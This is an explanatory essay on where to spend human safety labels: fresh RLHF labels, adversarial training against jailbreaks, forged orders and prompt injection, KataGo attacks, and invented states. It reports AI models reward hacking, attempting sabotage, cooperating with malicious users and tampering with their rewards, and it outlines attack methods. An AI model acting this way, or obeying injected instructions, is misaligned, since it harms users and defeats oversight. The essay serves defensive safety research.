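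Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results, but by the fourth round this meant four times as many labels as in the first. With only the newest labels, the fourth round still did much better than the first on the same number of labels. A sample of that size drawn from all the rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone. So both the age and number of labels mattered, and some old labels were as useful as new ones.

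The policy's starting point also mattered. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy in every round and trained it against the improved reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation, partly because their replies had become less varied. This casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that each round continues from the last. A developer who finds an exploit may have to return to an earlier policy as well as correct the reward model.

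Collecting more labels without changing the policy that produces the replies gives quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL allowed, σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true quality, and p is the share of labelled replies that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons can include at most 2M different replies, and the more replies there are, the harder it is to find a better one by chance. The best of 1,000 random replies is only slightly better than the best of 500.

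In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The best gain closely followed √(ln M), though for the smallest reward model ln M fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of labels from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise it by only 25%.

Aouad and colleagues did not study repeated collection, but their limit suggests a reason it might help. Suppose the team wants a gain of 5σ and every labelled reply is relevant. With labels from one fixed policy, the formula requires at least 134,000 comparisons. If the team instead made the gain in two rounds of 2.5σ, collecting new replies from the improved policy for the second, the minimum would be 11 comparisons in each round. Real projects would need far more than 22, since these are only lower limits. The calculation also assumes that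 the improved policy's replies vary as much in quality as the original's, whereas RLHF tends to make replies more alike. Even so, several small batches from successive policies can produce the same gain with far fewer labels than one large batch from an old policy.

### Labels on other models' replies

If covering the current policy's behaviour were all that mattered, labels on its own replies would always be better than labels on another model's. Practitioners generally prefer to label the model's own replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends preference data from recent versions of the model in training, though in practice "on-policy" often means only that the replies come from the same family of models.

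Experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO) show exceptions. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a basic 7-billion-parameter model learned more from pairs of replies written by a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model than from its own. The stronger model's replies scored much higher, which probably explains the gain. Two models that had already been through thorough instruction training learned more from their own replies.

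*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested two rounds of training with every ordering of a model's own replies and outside replies. Models that had trained on outside replies in the first round learned more from their own in the second. In other cases, the model Zephyr did worse with its own replies than with outside ones. The researchers suggest that outside replies are better for introducing new preferences and a model's own for refining them.

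This fits the earlier results on coding agents, where a weak student's own attempts made poor training data. To teach its assistant to ask permission before deleting anything, the team could start with examples from another model and switch to the assistant's own behaviour once it has begun asking.

The kind of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports experiments supporting the hypothesis that a model's own replies help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as maths, and make little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. If this holds for safety, fresh labels would matter more for judging whether a command destroys data than for judging the tone of a reply to someone in distress. None of these three comparisons settles this, because they measured general quality rather than safety.

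### Chat labels and agent tasks

Even fully up-to-date labels can miss the states where a system misbehaves. In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

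The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training, using requests like those people send to a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Collecting new labels every week would not have solved the problem if they had also come from chats. Good results on a chat-based test would have made the model look safer than it was.

Agent tasks are an ordinary use of current models, and the team's assistant does little else. This failure was therefore a gap in the coverage of ordinary use, although supporters of adversarially chosen states could cite it as evidence that ordinary data leaves dangerous gaps. Three remedies worked, and none depended on an adversary searching for the model's weakest states. One was to make the safety training more diverse, which means that much of the problem was that the labels covered too few kinds of real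 task. Another was to prevent the cheating, which happened in states that the model visited in training, where a reviewer could in principle have caught it. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour.

Deliberately built states still helped researchers discover the problem. Some tests gave the model an opportunity for sabotage that might rarely appear in a random sample of its work. The study therefore supports training on a wider range of real tasks and using constructed situations to check whether the training worked.

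A random sample of visited states doesn't guarantee that coverage. If the company also used its assistant as a chatbot, and 95% of all sessions were chats, 3,000 random labels would include only about 150 agent sessions. Those 150 would have to cover deployments, databases, passwords and everything else the agent can damage. The team would do better to set a minimum number of labels for each kind of task.

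### When more labels are enough

The FAR.AI essay warned that a policy might exploit its reward model faster than people could correct it. In a later discussion, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI conceded that this is mainly a problem of getting enough labels in plain RLHF, by which he meant a loop where people keep judging a recent policy's behaviour. At worst, he argued, the policy would jump from one exploit to the next without settling, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought the number of labels needed might be a serious obstacle, perhaps growing exponentially where a more robust method would need only linear growth.

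The experiments largely support the concession. Fresh labels prevented the failures in Pong, improved Anthropic's chatbot without increasing the total number of labels, and reduced over-optimisation over four rounds. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved also gives some support to Gleave's worry about exponential growth, at least when all the labels come from one fixed policy. Whether stronger policies will need more labels is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, but they tested only those two sizes. They also warn that their results may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

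Collecting more labels doesn't help when reviewers prefer the exploit, because the new labels reinforce the reward model's mistake. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to click "thumbs up" at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict those clicks could learn to reward flattery. Studies with gold models can't show this problem, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

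The concession also assumes that the developers can try again after a failure. They can go through dozens of bad versions of a chatbot that overuses emojis before one works, but they can't do that with a coding assistant whose next exploit deletes the production database and its backups. Testing each version in a copy of the company's systems would help only if the copy contained the states in which the exploit appears.

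To check which situation it is in, the team can have reviewers compare about 200 pairs of the new version's actions, chosen at random within each kind of task, before they see the reward model's scores. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours, which is enough to distinguish 72% agreement between the reviewers and the reward model from 57%. If agreement has dropped and recovers after retraining, the team was short of fresh labels. If agreement is high but a slower investigation of a few dozen of the same actions finds serious failures, the reviewers are missing them too, and the team should improve the reviewers' judgements before collecting more labels.

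## Whether labels on attacks protect against other failures

Labels on attacks help a system resist those attacks, but their value depends largely on what else they improve. Suppose the team of four writes 500 messages that pretend to come from a manager and tell the coding assistant to delete something. Reviewers label the assistant's responses, and the developers retrain it. The assistant might learn only to refuse messages that look like the team's forgeries. It might learn to check who has the authority to order a deletion, which would also stop forgeries the team never thought of. Or it might become more careful about deletions in general, and destroy less data when it misreads an honest request.

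The assistant will do well in all three cases if the team tests it on more of the team's own forgeries. To tell the cases apart, the team needs attackers who can change their methods and a random sample of ordinary sessions. Few experiments include both, but a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did.

### Redwood's injury filter

Paul Christiano, who in 2016 described training a system in a game against an adversary, also proposed the Redwood project. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. They counted a new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced a physical injury to any character. One language model proposed sentences, and a smaller one, the filter, blocked those that might contain an injury. The task was a stand-in for real catastrophes, and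 most people can recognise an injury in a story even though nobody can write a formula that does.

Contractors first labelled 166,210 ordinary snippets (three sentences and a continuation) for training. About 10% contained injuries, because the researchers favoured stories likely to include them. The project then added 18,910 labelled adversarial examples in three rounds:

| Source of the examples | Training labels | Share with an injury |
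|---|---:|---:|
| Contractors working by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| A language model's rewordings of the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained a new filter after each round. For the final comparison, they gave all four filters 166,210 labels each by removing an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of label rather than the number. The last filter had about 147,300 ordinary labels and 18,910 adversarial ones.

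To measure failures in ordinary use, contractors labelled another 100,033 snippets chosen at random, of which 2.4% contained an injury. The researchers first estimated that the filter with only ordinary labels cut this rate to about 0.003%, and that adversarial training left it at about 0.002%. Those estimates rest on very few failures. In the final version of the paper, the first and last filters each missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and one of the filters in between missed three. With two failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002% to 0.007%. Adversarial training could therefore have made the filter several times safer in ordinary use, or less safe, and the researchers could not have detected it with this test. They would have needed around two million random snippets to detect a halving of the rate.

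Much of the first filter's success came from a very strict cutoff. The filters blocked any sentence to which they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, so they also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets. A story generator can propose another sentence, and people rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. But a coding assistant would be nearly useless if a filter blocked a quarter of its harmless commands.

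The tests with attackers gave a clearer result. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the first filter and 26 minutes to get one past the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The conference abstract reports that the time without the tool tripled, but the final version of the paper gives an increase of 2.2 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). In eight hours, an attacker with the tool would find about 18 failures instead of 37. That might discourage a casual attacker, but it does little for a system in which a single failure is unacceptable.

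Some of the protection carried over from one method of attack to another. Attacks with the tool took longer against each successive filter, including those trained before the researchers added any examples made with the tool. Examples aimed at the last filter also worked nearly as well against the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had created few new weaknesses and that most of the remaining ones were old.

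### Why the filter stayed easy to fool

Later in 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of its first announcement of these results had been too positive, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of what the project had achieved. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and it fell well short. Adversarial training had neither lowered the rate of random failures nor removed blatant ones. After the paper came out, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character unmistakably dies of an injury. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through.

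The researchers gave several explanations, which they describe as informed speculation. One is that most of the adversarial examples were borderline. They had told contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to hint at one. In a typical example, a character alludes to a killing that happened the day before. The filter's training included few blatant injuries in disguise, so it is not surprising that it failed to catch them. Rewarding contractors for the worst failure they could find, rather than the lowest score, might have worked better.

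The researchers also updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. If the researchers had retrained the filter after every small batch, the old tricks would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to find new ones.

The most important explanation here is that the filter may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Text altered word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly, and a filter can learn to flag odd text without getting better at detecting injuries. Attackers will then need more time, but ordinary failures will continue at the same rate. Redwood Research suspects that this accounts for much of the measured gain. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the random test was too small to detect a moderate improvement.

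A follow-up check showed that the filter had not learned the adversarial examples well. It rated more than 99% of a held-out set made with the tool as more likely safe than not, although contractors had labelled about two-thirds of the set as injuries. It could still block many of these examples because its cutoff was so low. The researchers partly blame the filter's small size of 304 million parameters. They don't think the project proves that adversarial training fails, since a larger model and better choices might have changed the result.

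Redwood Research also came to think that it had picked the wrong kind of catastrophe. However carefully people had trained the filter, it could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. The disasters that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, take skill, and a capable system can avoid them by not attempting them. The team's assistant could destroy the production database through either kind of failure. If it obeys a forged order, it has the skill to do the right thing and needs to learn when to refuse. If it confuses the test database with the real one, labels on forged orders probably won't help.

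### The same number of ordinary examples

Labelling attacks also means giving up other labels that the same people could have produced. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured that loss in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Workers wrote questions about the same set of short passages. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to write questions in the ordinary way or to try to fool a language model, with a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group, matched passage by passage.

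The table shows how often one of these models, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on 11,330 questions. In the middle column, the training questions came from workers trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Questions meant to fool a model | Only questions that did fool it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier adversarial questions | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
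| News articles | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Trivia | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| Wikipedia passages | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| Arithmetic and counting (DROP) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and mostly did harm on others. DROP was an exception among the outside tests, but its makers had also collected its questions by trying to fool models. The harm was worse for an older model, BERT. On nine of twelve outside tests, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than on adversarial questions that had fooled a model, and on six of those nine the gap was more than ten percentage points.

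The workers' incentives explain some of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, and workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking them. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on the second sample gets little practice at answering "when" questions, which it will often need to do. This may also be why the questions in the middle column usually made better training data than the successful questions alone. A safety team that keeps only the attacks that worked could narrow its data in the same way.

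Adding the new questions to a larger set of ordinary questions reduced the harm, and the adversarial questions then matched the ordinary ones on more of the tests. But for BERT, ordinary questions still worked better on several tests.

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether more rounds would change the result. Their models had to decide whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Workers wrote statements in one of three ways: with no model to fool, trying to fool a fixed model, or trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 statements, at about one round a day. Experts separately wrote about 1,000 test questions without trying to fool any model.

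Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial statements kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements aimed at an updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for humans. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, and the model trained on statements aimed at the unchanging opponent came in between.

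This supports Redwood's view that it should have updated its filter more often. As the opponent improved, workers could no longer repeat themselves, and their statements became longer, more complex and more varied. The test contained no attacks, so the benefit extended beyond the adversarial data.

The gain did not extend to two outside test sets, where all three models scored about the same as each other and no better than the model the researchers had started with. The experts' questions were about the same ten paragraphs as the training data. Wallace and colleagues had covered those paragraphs more thoroughly without making the model better at reading other ones. For the coding assistant, the comparable gain would be in the company's own databases and deployment tools, and it might disappear if the company moved to different ones.

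Adversarial statements also took workers longer to write and check, and cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. The researchers still considered them better value in the long run, because additional ordinary statements eventually added little. A small team may never collect enough labels to reach that point. The first four rounds, in which ordinary data did best, used 2,200 statements before checking, and the team of four can produce about 3,000 labels in a year. Adversarial data could overtake ordinary data earlier or later in safety work, where ordinary sessions contain so few failures to learn from.

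### Plain requests and disguised ones

Those two experiments measured reading ability. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) made a similar comparison for safety, using requests that a chatbot should refuse. Its researchers collected thousands of tactics from real users' attempts to get round chatbots' safety training. They had AI models apply these tactics to plain harmful requests, which gave a large set of disguised ones. They also made plain harmless requests that sounded dangerous and disguised harmless requests that looked like attacks.

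The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of this collection, along with general instructions. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave in to harmful requests, and the last shows how often it refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

| Safety data in training | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Attacks from another source | Harmless requests refused |
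|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Each kind of data worked best against requests of its own kind. Training on disguised requests cut failures on plain ones by 65%, while training on plain requests cut failures on disguised ones by only 19%. The disguised data also protected much better against attacks from another source. These results suggest that labels on attacks help with simple cases more than the reverse.

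Without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. It had apparently learned to react to the disguise, much as Redwood's filter may have done. It also gave in to 44.3% of attacks from the other source, compared with 16.0% with them. A model that judges a request by its disguise will miss an attack that uses a different one. Seeing harmless requests in the same disguise forces the model to pay attention to what they ask for. To apply this to forged messages, the team would add genuine but strangely worded orders from managers, which the assistant should obey.

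Training on all four kinds gave the best balance. Some of that advantage may come from size, since the mixture had 200,000 examples and the whole collection had only about 100,000 plain ones. The plain requests came from an AI model rather than real traffic, and they measure how the chatbot handled undisguised misuse, not its ordinary mistakes.

*WildTeaming at Scale* does not test how much a small set of human labels would improve safety, because AI models wrote both the requests and the replies. Training on just 2,000 of these examples made the model significantly safer, but it took up to 60,000 to reach a success rate above 95%, counting both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

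### Go programs after training against an attack

Scarce labels can't explain every failure to generalise. Labels aren't scarce in Go, because the rules decide who won, yet KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent built to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so nearly all the states in its training were ones it had visited. The opponent won by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which the program fails to recognise as in danger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search before each move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

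This is strong evidence that practice in visited states, in any amount, can leave a serious weakness in place. Later results are less encouraging for training on states chosen to make a system fail. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions based on the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against it.

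They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, in case its design caused the weakness. The table shows how often new attackers won. More search makes a program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps per move.

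| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo's added positions, 2023 version | A different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's added positions, 2024 version | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Variant by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Variant by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
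| Different type of network | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker almost never won once the defender had more time to search. Attackers generally needed more computing power than before, but still much less than the defenders. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat, and the last attacker in the series used 26%.

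Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring. Human players see little difference between the versions and can easily learn to defend against all of them. The program had learned from many examples to handle particular rings, but it had not learned what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the underlying cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

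They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But such a collection is hard to produce. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. The imbalance could be worse if people had to find and label each attack. Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes to find one failure in the last filter, about as long as the team of four would take to label five ordinary actions.

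### A rule that carried over to new tasks

The strongest evidence that training on attacks can bring wider benefits comes from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of whom the model should obey when instructions conflict. The company that provides the model comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and last any text returned by a tool, such as a web page.

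Each training task had a rule from a trusted source, such as not to reveal a PIN. An attacker model wrote a message from a less trusted source to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. The attacker could test its message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise it based on the result, so the attacks changed as GPT-5-Mini improved. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept to the rule. People reviewed these programs, but no one labelled the model's replies.

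The researchers left out any task that needed judgement to grade, including ordinary requests for harmful information, because using an AI judge would invite reward hacking. They kept the tasks simple so that the only hard part was deciding which instruction to follow. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

To test the result, they hired 127 people to attack the original and retrained models on the 19 types of task used in training. Attackers could refine their messages as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty that was usually $510. They succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task. They succeeded in only 11.7% against the retrained model, although they averaged 52 attempts per task. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked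 the replies.

These were new attacks on familiar tasks. The next table shows how often the model did the right thing on other kinds of task.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Provider's instructions against the user's | 84% | 95% |
| Developer's instructions against the user's | 83% | 95% |
| Provider's instructions against the developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in tool results (OpenAI's test) | 44% | 100% |
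| Malicious instructions hidden in tool results (outside test) | 88% | 91% |
| Difficult safety requests, with a written safety policy | 93.4% | 99.3% |

The last row is the most impressive, because none of the training tasks involved judging whether a request was harmful. Guo and colleagues suggest that a user who asks for something harmful is in conflict with the safety policy, so a model that has learned whom to obey will also follow the policy more reliably. This helps only if someone has written the policy and put it in the model's instructions.

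Training made the model slightly worse at everyday requests. Its replies beat those of an older model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of how well users liked its style also fell. Leaving the harmless requests that looked forbidden out of the training data raised the average score for resisting attacks from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3% to 61.3%. *WildTeaming* had found the same thing on a much smaller model.

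It is not certain why this worked better than training in Go. The tasks all depended on one rule that a language model can put into words, and GPT-5-Mini already followed it most of the time. The attacks covered 19 types of task and were adapted as the model changed. KataGo had no such rule, and most of its attackers used a single idea. The researchers did not test these differences separately or compare their method with training on the same number of ordinary conversations.

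The retrained model was still vulnerable. When the researchers trained a new attacker against a fixed copy of it, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, though more slowly when a second model checked the replies. The results from human attackers also look less reassuring if one success is enough. If each attacker had an independent 11.7% chance of success, a group of 17, the usual number assigned to each task type, would have an 88% chance of at least one. Successes probably cluster on the easier task types, so the chance would be lower for the harder ones.

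None of these tests measured honest mistakes. Training an assistant to ignore forged orders would not obviously make it better at telling a test database from a real one. The team would have to check that separately on a sample of ordinary sessions kept out of training.

*IH-Challenge* used no human labels, so it is also weak evidence for using them on attacks. A program can check whether the assistant deleted a protected table or sent a password outside the company, so the team could generate and grade thousands of such attacks in a copy of its systems without a reviewer. The team would need reviewers for cases a program can't judge, such as a convincing forgery. Guo and colleagues left such cases out, and Redwood's project, which relied on human judgement throughout, found much less benefit beyond the attacks it trained on.

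## Whether people can judge states that no system has visited

The team of four invented its forged messages, but any reviewer could read them. A program that searches for informative states may produce some that nobody can understand. A person's label on such a state is little better than a guess, even if the correct label would have taught the model a lot.

Baum and Lang faced this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a program to tell handwritten digits apart. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment. The algorithm took images of two different digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and searched the blends between them for the point where one digit turned into the other. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to label one blend after another, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the one that was barely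 recognisable.

The resulting classifier did worse than three methods that learned from extra real digits. It even did worse than a rule that put the boundary halfway between the two starting images without any human answers. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

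Many researchers concluded that invented questions were useless in practice. Bary disagrees, arguing that finding the exact edge of a category is an unnatural task and that the algorithm never used additional real examples. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) supports this objection with a later experiment, in which a person marked where one class turned into another along a line of images from a modern image generator. After ten questions, classifiers trained this way were better on all three datasets than classifiers trained on labels for single images.

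Another remedy is to use what researchers call local queries, which ask only about small changes to real examples. The team could take a session in which the assistant deleted rows from a test database, replace the test database with the production one, and ask a reviewer to judge the same command. The reviewer would find the rest of the session familiar because it really happened.

### How ReQueST invents its questions

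Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an algorithm called ReQueST, which asks about behaviour that no system has carried out. It works like this:

1. A program takes random actions in the training environment. Developers use the records to train an environment model, which learns how episodes usually start and what each action leads to.
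2. Developers train an ensemble of reward models on a few labelled demonstrations. The models classify each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The algorithm composes four hypothetical behaviours. They maximise the ensemble's disagreement, the predicted reward, the predicted danger, and the difference from behaviour that already has labels.
4. A user labels every step of the four behaviours.
5. Developers retrain the reward models on all the labels, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the user is satisfied.
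6. The agent plans its actions using the environment model and the reward model.

The four goals are used in place of the value of information, which is too hard to calculate here. Behaviours with high predicted reward expose reward hacking before anyone uses the agent. Those with high predicted danger provide examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise scarce. Novelty helps most at the start, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor.

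The algorithm picks the behaviour τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ).

J(τ) measures how well the behaviour meets one of the four goals, p(τ) is its probability under the environment model, and λ (lambda) sets how much realism counts. Suppose the ensemble's disagreement is 0.1 for a routine session with a probability of 1 in 100, and 0.6 for a strange one with a probability of 1 in a million. With λ at 0, the algorithm selects the strange session for labelling. With λ at 0.1, the routine session scores −0.36 and the strange one −0.78, so the algorithm selects the routine one. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.05.

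### The test against labels on visited states

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used labels on visited states. One used states that the current policy visited in training, and the other used states reached by random actions. In one task, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering a trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The reward models trained on visited states recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

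ReQueST also caught a mistake that would have led to reward hacking. The demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher reward for going further in that direction. The behaviours with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral.

The researchers designed the task to favour invented states. In training, the agent started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near it, but in the test it started close by. ReQueST could request labels for a jump to any point on the map, including jumps the agent could not make. It learned faster than a version that requested labels for random points, but that version could also cover the trap, so much of ReQueST's advantage probably came from access to the whole map. A program with access to the true rewards stood in for the user, and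 the results come from only three runs with different random seeds.

The other tests give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Did conditions change after training? | Best λ | ReQueST compared with labels on visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with a trap | Yes | 0 | Much better |
| Recognising digits | Yes, to digits absent from the training tasks | Intermediate | Better |
| The same two tasks under training conditions | No | Not reported | The same or worse |
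| Car Racing, a video game | No | Infinite | Better |

With an infinite λ, each step must follow from the last as the environment model predicts. In the digits test, that model was trained on all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate examples of the digits it would face later. A team preparing for a new kind of attack may have no examples of it to train the model on.

The third row supports labelling visited states when conditions stay the same, but Car Racing is an exception. Its clips of visited states were too similar and rarely showed the car leaving the road. ReQueST generated clips of the car going off the road, and removing these hurt its performance more than removing any other kind. When the algorithm had more freedom, its clips became incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start each one from a real state. The best clips to label in Car Racing therefore showed realistic behaviour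 that ordinary driving seldom produced.

### The same method with human labellers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena. In one version it had to avoid falling off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the agent's reward, so the agent could tamper with its reward by moving them.

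Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to stay safe, and their recordings trained the environment model. Contractors then spent ten hours judging 700 imagined video clips. The first 500 came from random actions, and the other 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues didn't use the searches for uncertainty and novelty, and they replaced the three labels with "reward sketches", curves that a contractor draws to show how well the agent is doing at each moment.

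In the version with the edge, ReQueST produced 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agents fell off more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training violations were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent. In the version with the blocks, the ordinary agent mostly tampered with its reward, while the ReQueST agent collected apples.

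The experiment shows that people can judge imagined states well enough to train a fairly safe agent. It doesn't show whether they would have done better by judging visited states, because the ordinary agent learned from the true reward instead of human labels.

For every hour of judging, the contractors spent 16 hours on the exploration that made the questions possible. At five minutes a label, the team of four could produce 1,920 labels in 160 hours, well over half its annual total. The team could save most of the exploration time if it already had a realistic copy of the company's systems.

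The clips were small and often blurred. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues think this made the feedback worse. The agent stopped improving after about 250 sketches, so more labels on such clips would probably have helped little.

The instructions told contractors to score a clip 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. Clips with no apple in view also scored 0, so the reward model could not distinguish an unreadable clip from a harmless one. A separate "I don't know" answer would have avoided this. Angluin and colleagues study learners that receive such answers, and in one version the learner may classify those cases either way. That is reasonable for a blur between two digits, but an assistant should ask a person before making a deletion that its reviewers couldn't judge.

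Simple labels worked badly in these arenas. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so a reward model trained on the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" had very few examples of success. Sketches also recorded how close the agent was to an apple or a danger. The method still worked when the researchers removed every unsafe recording, partly because people could mark the agent's approach to the edge as bad.

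Some dangers have no visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything is fine until it lets go. Similarly, the steps before a command that deletes the production database might look normal, so reviewers would need to see the command itself in an imagined session.

### Sessions written by language models

Blurry pictures are less of a problem for a coding assistant, because its states are mostly text, which a language model can write. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, including user requests and tool results. Three graduate students rated the realism of a sample at an average of 4.09 out of 5. They rated the users' requests lowest, probably because the synthetic users put all the background into one message, while real users often write shorter ones.

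Five of the researchers checked all 1,000 records and changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts. They could see the existing labels, so this result overstates how easy the records are to judge. They also corrected the cause, type of failure or resulting harm in 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records. When three annotators independently labeled 50 unsafe records, they matched the final label for the type of failure only 67% of the time. A team that wants to know what went wrong should expect more errors than one that needs only a safe or unsafe verdict.

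*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested the basic verdict more directly. It ran agents in automatically generated scenarios and had two people independently judge each of 160 sessions. The pairs agreed on 128 sessions, or 80%. That is slightly higher than the agreement among the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

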